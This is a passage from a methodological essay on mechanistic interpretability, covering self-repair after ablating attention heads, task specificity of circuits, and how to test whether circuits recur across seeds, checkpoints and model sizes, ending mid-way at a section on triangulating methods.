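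Cartwright seems right about the toaster, at least if we leave the bolt in place. Neural networks are a much easier case, because researchers can change each activation separately in software.

### What frozen weights guarantee

A trained network's weights stay fixed while it processes a prompt. When a researcher zeroes one attention head, the inputs to later components may change, but every other component still computes the same function of its inputs. The full computational graph is therefore modular by construction, and no experiment on activations could show otherwise.

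What can fail is a description of a component's role. "This head supplies the answer" describes the head's effect on the output, and that effect depends on what the other components are doing. Suppose that a head contributes p to the logit of the correct name, and a later backup head contributes b, where

b = 1.5 − 0.75p

Normally p is 2.0, so b is zero and the two heads together contribute 2.0. If a researcher ablates the first head, p becomes zero, b rises to 1.5, and the logit falls by only 0.5. The equation for b holds in both cases, but a researcher who left out the backup would have predicted a fall of 2.0.

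The fault therefore lies in the account's choice of variables, and including b as a variable corrects it.

### Self-repair

A component's direct effect is what it adds to the logit without going through any later component. Its total effect also includes what happens when later components respond to it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair as the gap between the two when they ablate a head:

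self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct token, and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. In the example, self-repair is −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5, or 75% of what the head contributed. A researcher who measured only the total effect would estimate the head's importance at a quarter of its direct effect.

The backup name movers in the IOI circuit were the first known case of such compensation. McGrath and colleagues (2023) then found a similar effect after ablating whole layers of a larger model, Chinchilla 7B, and named it the Hydra effect. Both findings came from narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B, and found self-repair in many later heads across several model families. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the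 model did better without the ablated head.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the three name movers in the IOI circuit. The average logit difference on their prompts fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

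To check that the backups were responsible, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers again while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact run. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, which is strong evidence that the backups' response matters. The drop is only about half of the 1.11 increase in the backups' direct contribution, but other components may have compensated for the frozen backups.

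The name "backup" describes these heads' role only on some inputs. Rushing and Nanda point out that the heads sometimes move names on more general text without any ablation. The heads also start moving names on IOI prompts when a researcher feeds them the residual stream that the name movers normally read.

### Replacement, released opposition and rescaling

Self-repair can occur without one component replacing another. Rushing and Nanda describe a later component that partly cancels an earlier one's contribution. If the earlier head adds 2.0 to the logit and a later neuron subtracts 70% of that, the net contribution is 0.6. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.6 instead of 2.0. Self-repair is 1.4, almost the same as in the backup example.

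Ablating the later component by itself separates the two cases, as the changes in the logit show:

| What the researcher ablates | With a silent backup | With an opposing neuron |
|---|---|---|
| The head | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| The later component | 0 | +1.4 |
| Both | −2.0 | −0.6 |

Both processes occur in the IOI circuit. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that two negative heads account for 39% of the self-repair after the name movers are ablated, and that the backup heads respond by a qualitatively different mechanism.

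Self-repair can even occur when no later head or MLP block responds. Before a transformer computes its logits, a normalization step called LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a factor S, which is proportional to the stream's size. Ablating a head often shrinks the stream, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything left in the stream counts for more. If nothing else changes, Rushing and Nanda's formula is

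Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 rather than −0.5, so a 2% change in scale masks 38% of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, but they treat this figure as a rough guide. LayerNorm seems to matter less in some other experiments. When Gong and colleagues froze the normalization factors, the IOI backups kept about 80% of the growth in their importance.

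Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is the visible result of a relationship that already holds in the intact model. They gave four models statements to judge true or false, and identified one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. Then they varied the signal in these neurons. A dose λ of +1 leaves the signal as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neurons the values they have on the opposite statement. The contribution of a later unit r closely followed a straight line:

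E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ is negative when the later unit opposes the answer more strongly, or supports it less, as the original signal gets stronger. Of the 81 units that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

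Fixed weights already guarantee that the later unit's function doesn't change. The experiment adds evidence that the unit responds gradually, rather than switching abruptly when a component fails. It doesn't show whether the later unit replaces the lost signal or stops opposing it, because the slope is negative in both toy examples above. Ahmad and colleagues tested only one task in detail, and the straight line holds only between −1 and +1. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed this line, all with negative slopes.

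Their dose scale also shows that zero ablation can insert a strong signal in the opposite direction to the one the researcher meant to remove. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one, so the neutral value is 2. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −2, which pushes it further towards "false" than the false statement does.

Measurements in a larger model suggest that self-repair usually comes from several sources at once. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) divides it into the release of copy-suppression heads, the response of all other heads and MLP blocks, and final normalization. When ten retrieval heads were ablated in GPT-2 XL, self-repair totaled 0.97 logits, including 0.51 from the other heads and MLP blocks. With twenty or more heads ablated, these components contributed at least twice as much as the copy-suppression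 heads.

### Finding backups that are silent in the intact model

A perfectly silent backup is hard to find because ablating it in the intact model has no effect. Gong and colleagues prove that it can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component if we look only at its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone. Their method, CoAx, therefore measures each candidate's ablation effect twice, before and after removing a chosen set S of primary components, and ranks candidates by the increase:

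score = (size of effect with S removed) − (size of effect with S present)

In the toy example, the backup's effect grows from 0 to 1.5. An irrelevant head scores zero because its effect stays at zero, and a head that is equally important in both conditions also scores zero.

Testing every pair of the 141 heads outside the name mover set would take 9,870 joint ablations. CoAx requires only two measurements for each head, plus two shared ones. On IOI, it ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time. The best score that used only the intact model did so 66.5% of the time.

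The most convincing control used other sets of three heads in place of the name movers. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to task performance and overall change to the output. Conditioning on these sets gave a success rate of only 40%, worse than chance. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers rather than to any disturbance of the same size.

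The evidence beyond IOI is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared CoAx scores with directly measured repair in twelve cases covering four kinds of head. The rank correlation was positive in eleven but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, the induction heads that CoAx selected completed a circuit better than random heads did, but they outperformed the models' next-strongest induction heads in only five.

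### Whether a circuit is specific to its task

A component's role can also be less specific than its label suggests. Removing a component may break a task because many tasks depend on it, just as cutting the power to a house stops the toaster along with everything else. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether circuits have this problem, using six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and easy and hard science questions. The five models they tested had 2 to 4 billion parameters and came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

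For each of 1,000 examples of a task, Li and Subramani found the top 10% of components by EAP-IG score. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared for at least half of the examples. Reuse is the average share of an example's own circuit that this task circuit covers. They then ablated the circuit on 200 new examples and measured the specificity gap:

gap = (accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit) − (average accuracy lost from ablating the other tasks' circuits)

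They did all this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the components and once with individual MLP neurons.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse across examples | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity gap, zero ablation | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, mean ablation | 1.6 points | 36.1 points |

Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks recurred from example to example, but ablating another task's circuit hurt performance on a task nearly as much as ablating that task's own circuit. Neuron circuits were much more task-specific, but few neurons recurred. A second attribution method produced the same contrast.

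The larger circuits overlap across tasks partly because they contain so many MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and each example's circuit contains about 24 components, nearly all of them MLP blocks, so circuits for different tasks could hardly avoid overlapping. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads mostly attended to the token at the start of the text. Another attended to digits in addition problems and to names in IOI prompts, so it may serve a general function that many tasks need.

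Li and Subramani also compared each circuit with a random set of the same size and, as far as possible, the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. On average, ablating the larger circuits removed 56% more of the model's original accuracy than ablating the random set. However, Llama-3.2-3B's addition circuit contains all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, leaving none for the random set, so the extra damage may partly reflect how much any task depends on MLP blocks.

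The parts of a circuit that belonged to only one task weren't much more specific to that task. Li and Subramani set aside the components that two tasks shared and ablated the rest of each circuit. For most tasks, this damaged other tasks at least as much as the task the circuit came from. Addition was the exception. When the rest of its circuit was ablated, addition lost 95% of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost an average of 25%.

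IOI was an exception among the neuron circuits, since ablating its circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani ran a further experiment on Gemma 2 2B using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a larger set of features, most of which are inactive at any time. Ablating the 256 features common to at least half of the IOI examples did not hurt performance, but ablating each example's own top features sharply lowered the probability of the right name. They conclude that the common features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from one example to the next, which may explain why ablating the neuron circuit had no effect on accuracy.

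Recurrence is therefore weak evidence that a circuit explains how a model performs a task, and results from training support this. Li and Subramani examined ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B from a training run on about 4 trillion tokens, this time counting only components that appeared in at least 95% of examples. Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44–67% depending on the task, and then declined. On IOI, it was 19–26% for most of the main training stage and fell to 7% after the final stage. The model was still near chance on addition, the science questions and the colour questions when reuse on those tasks was highest.

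Li and Subramani acknowledge that sharing components may be sensible for a network, since general-purpose parts could help it handle new tasks. A component with low specificity may still play a part in IOI, but its low specificity is a reason not to call it part of "the IOI circuit" if that label is supposed to distinguish IOI from addition. Larger models and tasks with longer answers might give different results.

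### A protocol for testing a role

These experiments suggest the following test of a claim such as "this head supplies the answer":

1. State the size of the head's expected direct and total effects, and which other components the claim assumes are working.
2. Ablate the head alone and measure both effects. Repeat with the normalization factors frozen, and with an ablation method other than zeroing.
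3. Rank the remaining components by how much their ablation effects grow once the head is gone.
4. Ablate the leading candidates alone and then together with the head. Compare the joint damage with the sum of the separate effects.
5. Ablate the head again while holding the candidates at their values from the intact run.
6. Repeat the joint ablation and the freezing test with random sets of the same size, type and depth.
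7. Measure the damage to unrelated tasks, and check how much ablating those tasks' circuits damages this one.

If a component's direct effect is large but its total effect is small, the claim should mention self-repair. If ablating the earlier and later components together does much more damage than the sum of ablating each alone, this suggests that the later one is a backup. If ablating only the later component improves performance, this suggests that it normally opposes the earlier one and that this opposition weakens when the earlier one is removed. If ablating random sets of components does as much damage as ablating the candidates, the experiment hasn't shown anything specific to the candidates.

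Comparing against several random sets of heads is better than comparing against one. When Gong and colleagues froze CoAx's top eight heads after ablating the name movers, the logit difference fell by 0.90. Freezing random sets of eight heads instead lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a spread of 0.37, so a single random set could have looked like a real backup. On ordinary text unrelated to IOI, ablating their selected heads along with the name movers changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.14, compared with 0.24 for random heads.

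### Consequences for model editing

Model editing means changing a few weights to alter one behaviour, such as the answer to a particular factual question. Self-repair can make an edit less effective than its designer expects. If the edit disables the head in the toy example, the backup restores three quarters of that head's contribution. Changes other than ablation can also trigger self-repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* also found it in Pythia-410M after the weights of the model's retrieval heads were stored at much lower precision, using a deliberately crude method.

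Low specificity creates the opposite problem, because an edit may change too much. Li and Subramani warn that editing a weight matrix to alter one fact may affect other behaviours that use the same matrix. Editing individual neurons would probably affect fewer other behaviours. But only a small share of the neurons in each example's circuit recur across examples, so editing just those neurons could fail to change the answer for some phrasings of the same question. Li and Subramani's results apply less directly to methods that adjust a direction in the activations and leave the rest of the component unchanged.

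Edits also change how important the remaining components are. Ablating the toy backup has no effect while the first head is working, but reduces the output by 1.5 logits once that head is gone. Someone who makes several edits therefore needs to measure the remaining components again after each one, rather than rely on importance scores from the original model.

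## Looking for the mechanism in other seeds, checkpoints and model sizes

Suppose someone retrains GPT-2 small ten times and finds name mover heads every time. Hitchcock and Woodward argue that explaining a neural circuit shared by snails and humans is not deeper, for that reason, than explaining one found in a single species of snail. By the same reasoning, finding the heads in all ten networks would widen the account's scope without deepening our explanation of the original network.

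Philip Kitcher's unificationist theory of explanation implies the opposite. On this theory, science advances understanding by using the same few patterns of argument to derive descriptions of many phenomena, so an account that covers more networks explains each one better. Hitchcock and Woodward reply with an example from cosmology. The microwave radiation left over from the big bang is about 3 degrees above absolute zero in every region of the universe. That generalization has enormous scope, but it isn't clear that any intervention could test it, and it would have been false if the early universe had been slightly different.

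They also argue that Kitcher can't account for explanatory depth. Kitcher denies that birth control pills explain why Mr Jones isn't pregnant, because citing Jones's sex is part of a more unified set of explanations. If being less unified than a rival disqualifies an explanation, then Galileo's law explains nothing, since Newton's laws are more unified. If it only makes an explanation shallower, then the pills do explain why Jones isn't pregnant, just not very deeply. Weslake's version of generality avoids this problem by counting the possible systems an explanation applies to, but finding the circuit in one more actual network doesn't increase that range.

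Recurrence is better evidence about training. If we ask why networks of this design acquire name mover heads, the seed is a background condition, and finding the heads with every seed shows that the answer doesn't depend on it. The variables in such an explanation include the training data, the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights) and the number of layers, all of which researchers can intervene on. Recurrence also helps researchers judge which published findings are likely to apply to an unexamined network.

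### Five ways for two circuits to correspond

A head's number within its layer means nothing outside its own network. If a researcher swaps two heads in a layer, along with their weights, the network's output stays the same, so there is no reason to expect head 9.9 of a retrained GPT-2 small to be a name mover. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five axes along which components of two networks might correspond instead:

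- function: they do the same job
- position: they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth
- development: they emerge after a similar amount of training
- relation: they interact with other components in the same way, as induction heads do with previous token heads
- configuration: they occupy similar regions of the space of possible weights or activations

Trott thinks function is probably the only axis on which two circuits must match to count as the same. A match on the other axes makes it more plausible that they are the same, and a mismatch may reveal something about how the networks differ.

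To try out the scheme, Trott looked for previous token heads in the Pythia models. The networks came from a collection that van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) describe in *PolyPythias*. They retrained five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds each, which makes ten networks per size including the originals. Trott took nine seeds of four sizes and measured how strongly each head attends to the preceding token:

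R = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A(i, i − 1)

A(i, i − 1) is the share of token i's attention that goes to the token before it, and the sum runs from the second token to the last in a sentence of n tokens. A head with R = 0.6 puts an average of 60% of its attention on the preceding token.

The heads emerged at around step 1,000, after roughly 2 billion tokens, in all four model sizes, and the training step alone accounted for 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score. The larger models developed these heads slightly earlier, faster and to a higher peak. The heads' position varied much more than their timing. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, they tended to emerge in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others, and position differed even more between model sizes.

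The curves for two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99. However, 12 of Trott's 16 checkpoints come from the first 1,000 steps, when there was little to measure, and any two curves that stay low during those steps and rise afterwards will be strongly correlated. The result still rules out large delays, such as a seed in which the heads appear only at step 50,000. Trott also notes that an attention pattern doesn't establish a head's function, which would take an intervention.

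Heads in two models can also seem to match in function on some prompts but differ on others. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for heads that attend from an ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, such as from "lamb" to "marinated". They found candidates in both Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M. When they moved the clarifying word further away or changed its part of speech, the heads in the small model were much less robust, while several in the larger model still attended to it.

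Trott accepts that someone who only wants to understand one particular network can ignore these comparisons. But many researchers hope their findings will apply to other networks. The universality hypothesis is that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. Trott quotes a 2020 essay in which Chris Olah and colleagues imagined a kind of periodic table of features if the hypothesis held in its strongest form. If it were mostly false, they wrote, researchers would have to study a handful of important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

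Another objection is that automated tools will soon find the circuits in any new network, so nobody will need to generalize from old ones. Trott replies that researchers would still need a vocabulary for describing what those circuits have in common. That is a good reason to keep developing the theory, but testing a network directly gives better evidence for a claim about it than extrapolating from related networks.

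### Attention heads in retrained networks

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared heads on a much larger scale in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained 26 variants of a GPT-style model, with 2, 4, 8 or 12 layers. There were 50 networks of each variant, except for the 12-layer variants (the size of GPT-2 small), which had five each.

To score a head, they used the table of attention it produces on a prompt, which shows how much each token attends to each earlier one. These tables are comparable across networks because the tokens are the same. The procedure has four steps:

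1. Compute the cosine similarity between the head's table and that of every head in the same layer of another network. It is 1 if the two tables are proportional and 0 if they have no overlap.
2. Average each similarity over 100 prompts.
3. Keep the highest average, which belongs to the best match.
4. Repeat for all the other networks and average the results.

Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one 8-layer model, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models, and in the 8- and 12-layer models the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through. Three of the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit (7.3, 7.9 and 8.6) are within that range, in the eighth and ninth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers.

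Middle-layer heads were also the least like the other heads in their own layer, which complicates the result. A head in a layer of near-identical heads will have a close match in any retrained network. Suppose an early head's best match scores 0.95 and a random head from the same layer scores 0.90, while for a middle-layer head the scores are 0.70 and 0.30. The early head has the higher stability score, but the middle-layer head's match is far more specific. Attention tables also leave out what a head copies, so two heads with a perfect score could still write different things to the residual stream.

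Heads became much less stable across seeds as Bali and colleagues lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens. Layers with larger query weights also tended to be less stable, so the researchers replaced the optimizer Adam with AdamW, which also shrinks the weights a little at every step. This made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models, and in all the models without MLP blocks, while barely changing how well the models predicted text. Because changing the optimizer is an intervention on training, this is good evidence that how much heads vary between seeds depends partly on how networks are trained.

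Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was more stable than the heads, but they measured the two on different scales, so the size of the difference is hard to interpret. They also found that unstable heads mattered more to performance in later layers than in earlier ones, but the correlations within each layer were small and noisy.

They warn that circuits risk being "stochastic artifacts" unless researchers show that they recur. This conflates whether a circuit is an accident of training with whether it is the right account of the network. A circuit that appears with only one seed is an accident of training, but it may still be the right account of that network, just as the rare circuit is the right account of the snail that has it. Their medical example is stronger. Someone who trains a model on patient data and treats its circuits as clues to a disease should at least check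 that the circuits appear with other seeds. Even then, the models were all trained on the same patients' data, so recurrence can't rule out a quirk in that data.

### The same algorithm in different heads

Researchers can use checkpoints to test how long a mechanism persists within one training run. In 2024, Curt Tigges and colleagues studied how models perform four simple tasks, including IOI, over 300 billion tokens of training. Their study, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found circuits for these tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

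Name mover heads emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens in models of different sizes, at about the time the models learned the IOI task. Individual heads then gained and lost roles while performance held steady. Tigges and colleagues concluded that the overall algorithm stays the same when different heads implement it, and that it is similar across model sizes, although larger models have larger circuits.

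Copy suppression heads appear in both GPT-2 small and the Pythia models, but with opposite effects. In GPT-2 small, they make the correct name less likely. In the Pythia models, they help because both names are already likely when these heads act, and the heads suppress the one that occurs more often. A head can therefore follow the same rule in two networks but play a different part in the circuit, depending on its input.

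The evidence that the algorithm persists is incomplete. Tigges and colleagues observed that the same types of heads do the task, but the IOI dataset consisted of 70 ordinary prompts. On those prompts, the original three-step procedure gives the same answers as the graded rule that better fits Nainani and colleagues' DoubleIO results. To show that the network keeps one algorithm rather than the other, a researcher would have to run DoubleIO prompts at several checkpoints.

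### The emergence and shrinking of a syntactic circuit

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) traced a circuit for subject-verb agreement down to individual neurons, studying Pythia-1B and ten seeds of Pythia-410M. The model should prefer "is" to "are" after "The key to the cabinet", and "are" to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet".

They measured the agreement gap G, which is the average log probability of the correct verb for the original sentence minus that of the other verb. For a set of components, they then calculated

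necessity = (G − G_avg) / G

sufficiency = (G − G_swap) / (G − G_other)

G_avg is the gap after mean-ablating the components, and G_swap is the gap after replacing their activations with those from the sentence with the other subject. G_other is the gap when the unmodified model reads that sentence. Sufficiency is therefore 100% if swapping the components' activations has the same effect as swapping the subject.

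All ten seeds of Pythia-410M had learned agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000, with a median accuracy of 97%, but their circuits kept changing after that. The table shows roughly how many neurons at the subject's position it took to reach 50% on both measures, and which attention head at the end of the prompt scored highest. The percentage is the lower of that head's necessity and sufficiency.

| Seed | Neurons, step 2,000 | Neurons, end of training | Leading head, step 2,000 | Leading head, end of training |
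|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 12 | 22.11 (70%) | 22.11 (65%) |
| 1 | 462 | 6 | 19.15 (90%) | 19.15 (81%) |
| 2 | 345 | 48 | 23.10 (49%) | 21.9 (34%) |
| 3 | 491 | 30 | 23.11 (56%) | 23.0 (53%) |
| 4 | 446 | 255 | 17.8 (94%) | 22.6 (71%) |
| 5 | 477 | 29 | 20.15 (80%) | 20.15 (88%) |
| 6 | 569 | 8 | 21.6 (42%) | 22.4 (56%) |
| 7 | 473 | 14 | 17.3 (69%) | 17.3 (51%) |
| 8 | 467 | 14 | 22.7 (85%) | 16.13 (49%) |
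| 9 | 472 | 58 | 23.1 (59%) | 16.14 (32%) |

Every circuit needed fewer neurons at the end of training than at step 2,000, although seeds 2 and 9 needed even fewer partway through. The leading head changed in six of the ten networks. The fall in component reuse during OLMo-2-1B's training is another sign that circuits keep changing. By the end of training, the leading head in all ten networks was in the last third of the 24 layers, so the claim that a late head carries the subject's number holds for every seed. The claim that one head accounts for most of the effect fits seed 5 well but seed 9 badly.

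Seeds 3 and 4 are also the two outliers that van der Wal and colleagues had identified. Both had sudden spikes in training loss and ended with unusual accuracy on standard tests. Yao and colleagues found that the number of neurons needed for agreement jumped at each spike. Seed 3 did not get worse at agreement, yet none of the 12 neurons it needed at step 50,000 were among the 30 it needed at the end. A claim about particular neurons should therefore name the checkpoint as well as the network.

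### Testing the agreement circuit on new sentences

In Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues pruned the final circuit to one attention head (13.7) and 18 neurons. Ten neurons at the subject's position respond to plural nouns, the head carries the subject's number to the end of the prompt, and eight neurons there raise or lower the probability of each verb form. Swapping the circuit's activations changed the gap from 3.48 to −2.29, a shift of 5.77. Matching the other sentence's gap of −3.48 would have taken a shift of 6.96, so sufficiency was 5.77/6.96, or 83%. Necessity was 78%. They chose some of the neurons by hand and don't claim that the circuit is complete.

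They then tested this circuit on sentences that they had not used to find it:

| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Original template ("The guard near the doctors") | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause ("The guard that liked the doctor") | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause ("The guard that the doctor liked") | 76% | 80% |
| No intervening words ("The guard") | 67% | 78% |
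| 80 sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

The circuit also worked with 13 new subjects (82% sufficiency) and 36 new pairs of verbs (85%). Sufficiency stayed between 81% and 88% with extra adjectives and opening phrases such as "At the office".

Adding an adverb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", reduced it to 42%. The model still performed well on these sentences, with a slightly larger agreement gap than before, at 3.70. But swapping the circuit's activations lowered the gap only to 0.56, so on average the original verb form still scored higher. When there is an adverb, much of the information about number must reach the verb from outside the circuit.

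Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons at the end of the prompt may work only when the verb comes straight after a noun phrase. The last word doesn't have to be a noun, because the circuit works on "The guard that the doctor liked", which is a noun phrase that ends in a verb. If they are right, adding this condition to the claim would give it more guidance in Blanchard and colleagues' sense.

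These tests tried many kinds of sentence in a single network. The comparison between seeds covered many networks but used only one kind of sentence, so it is still unknown whether adverbs cause the same failure in the ten smaller networks. Checking this would be a good test of whether they share the mechanism or only its general layout.

### Neurons and features without counterparts

Individual neurons match less well than types of heads do. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, recorded activations on 5 million tokens in five independently trained copies of GPT-2 small. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in another copy with the most strongly correlated activations.

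With thousands of candidates, some neuron will correlate fairly well by chance. Nandan and colleagues therefore repeated the search after randomly mixing the activations within each layer of the other network. A mixed layer carries much the same information, but its units no longer correspond to individual neurons. They called a neuron universal if its best correlation with a real neuron exceeded its best correlation with a mixed unit by more than 0.5. A neuron with correlations of 0.8 and 0.35 would just miss the cutoff, since the difference is 0.45.

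By this standard, 4.7% of neurons were universal at step 100,000 and 5.7% at step 300,000. The share at step 300,000 depended heavily on the cutoff, ranging from 11.3% at a cutoff of 0.4 to 2.4% at 0.6. "Universal" is a generous label, because Nandan and colleagues compared one reference network with each of the others separately and counted a neuron as universal if it had a match in at least one of them. Over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint examined.

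Ablating the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially. Nandan and colleagues report that ablating all the other neurons changed the predictions very little, which is hard to believe as stated because the others make up about 95% of all neurons. Elsewhere they describe the other neurons as controls, so they may have ablated only some of them. Ablating equal numbers of universal and other neurons from the same layers would give a more convincing comparison.

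Sparse autoencoders add another source of variation, because their own training depends on a random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features each on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the autoencoder's seed. Only 30% of the features were shared. Because the language model was the same throughout, this result can't show whether retrained language models differ, but it does provide a baseline for comparing them. If two autoencoders trained on one network share 30% of their features, finding 30% in common between two networks is no evidence that the networks represent different things.

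Features that fail to match may still describe something real. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. Unstable features had little effect individually, but groups of them covered the same few dimensions each time, even though the individual features differed. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also reports notable similarity between the feature spaces of two autoencoders trained on Pythia-70M, despite differences between individual features. The average similarity score within a layer was 0.376, where an autoencoder compared with itself would score 1.

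Broad structure also recurred in a very small language model. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained four 3-million-parameter networks from different seeds and mapped how strongly each token's prediction depended on each attention head. The maps looked very similar, both during training and at the end. Similarity between maps is a looser standard than a match between individual heads.

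### Whether the networks behave alike

Two networks of the same design can give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared multiple-choice answers from networks trained with different random seeds, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa was about 0.5 at the end of training. If chance agreement on a four-choice test is 25%, a kappa of 0.5 means that two networks choose the same answer 62.5% of the time.

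*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models trained from five different seeds gave to every possible next token. Their predictions became more alike until about step 256, while the models were learning overall word frequencies, then moved apart until about step 2,000 as the models began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started. The models agreed much more closely on common words and function words (such as "the" and "of") than on rare words.

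It therefore makes sense to check that the networks perform the task equally well, and make similar mistakes, before comparing their circuits, since a difference in mechanism is unsurprising if the behaviour differs too.

### A procedure for comparing networks

1. State whether the claim of sameness concerns components, an algorithm or behaviour.
2. Choose the networks, and record what differs between them.
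3. Check that they behave alike on the task.
4. Match components by what they do on the same inputs, without using their labels.
5. Compare the match with a chance baseline, and with the variation between repeated searches on one network.
6. Intervene on the matched components in every network, using new prompts.
7. Report the result for each network, including the ones where the mechanism is missing.

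The evidence needed to show that networks share a mechanism depends on the level of the claim. To show that they behave alike, it is enough to compare their outputs. Showing that they use the same algorithm requires changing the same intermediate variable in each network and checking that the output changes as the algorithm implies, though the variable may be in different places. A claim about components also requires the matched heads or neurons to respond alike and have similar effects when ablated. Tigges and colleagues' result shows that a network can keep the same types of heads without keeping the same individual heads.

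If a circuit turns up in all n networks that a researcher examines, we can be 95% confident that at least a fraction 0.05^(1/n) of networks trained in the same way would have it. That is 37% for three networks, 55% for five, 74% for ten and 94% for fifty. Three seeds are enough to show that a circuit isn't unique to one network, but not that it is typical. Two of the ten Pythia-410M networks were outliers, and if that rate is representative, a sample of three seeds would miss such outliers entirely about half the time.

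Each PolyPythias seed changes both the starting weights and the order of the data, so comparing these networks can't show which of the two causes a difference. Separating them requires runs that vary only one. Most published models have a single seed, so claims about a mechanism's scope will usually have to rest on related models.

Matching each component to its most similar counterpart can pair several components with the same one. If three heads in one network all resemble a single head in another, each gets a high best-match score even though two of them have no counterpart of their own. One-to-one matching guards against this, though Bali and colleagues consider it unnecessary for their measure. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses Hungarian matching, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, and counts a feature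 as shared only if its similarity exceeds 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. That method compares directions in the activation space of a single network. Separately trained networks don't share such a space, so researchers have to compare activations or attention on the same text instead.

The chance baseline should have as many candidates as the real search, since the best of 1,000 random matches will be better than the best of ten. When Bali and colleagues let heads match across all layers, which gave each head more candidates, the scores rose slightly. For the interventions in step 6, the baseline is the effect of ablating random heads from the same layers. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) checked how much that effect depends on which random heads are drawn. In OLMo 1B, nine draws gave nearly the same result, but in Pythia 1B an apparently large effect came mostly from which heads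 happened to be drawn. The paper recommends at least five draws whenever the effect of the random heads is large or in an unexpected direction.

If a search finds no counterpart, the mechanism may be absent or the matching method may have failed. Researchers can test the method by running it on a network and a copy in which the heads, along with their weights, are shuffled within each layer. The two networks compute exactly the same thing, so a method that fails to match each head to its copy can't show that a mechanism is missing from a retrained network.

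## Checking the finding with independent methods

If activation patching, a gradient method and a sparse autoencoder all identify the same attention head as the one that writes the answer, we should be more confident than if only one did. How much more depends on whether all three could be wrong for the same reason. Philosophers of science call this kind of checking robustness analysis or triangulation, and they have long disagreed about when agreement between methods counts as evidence.

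### Agreement as evidence

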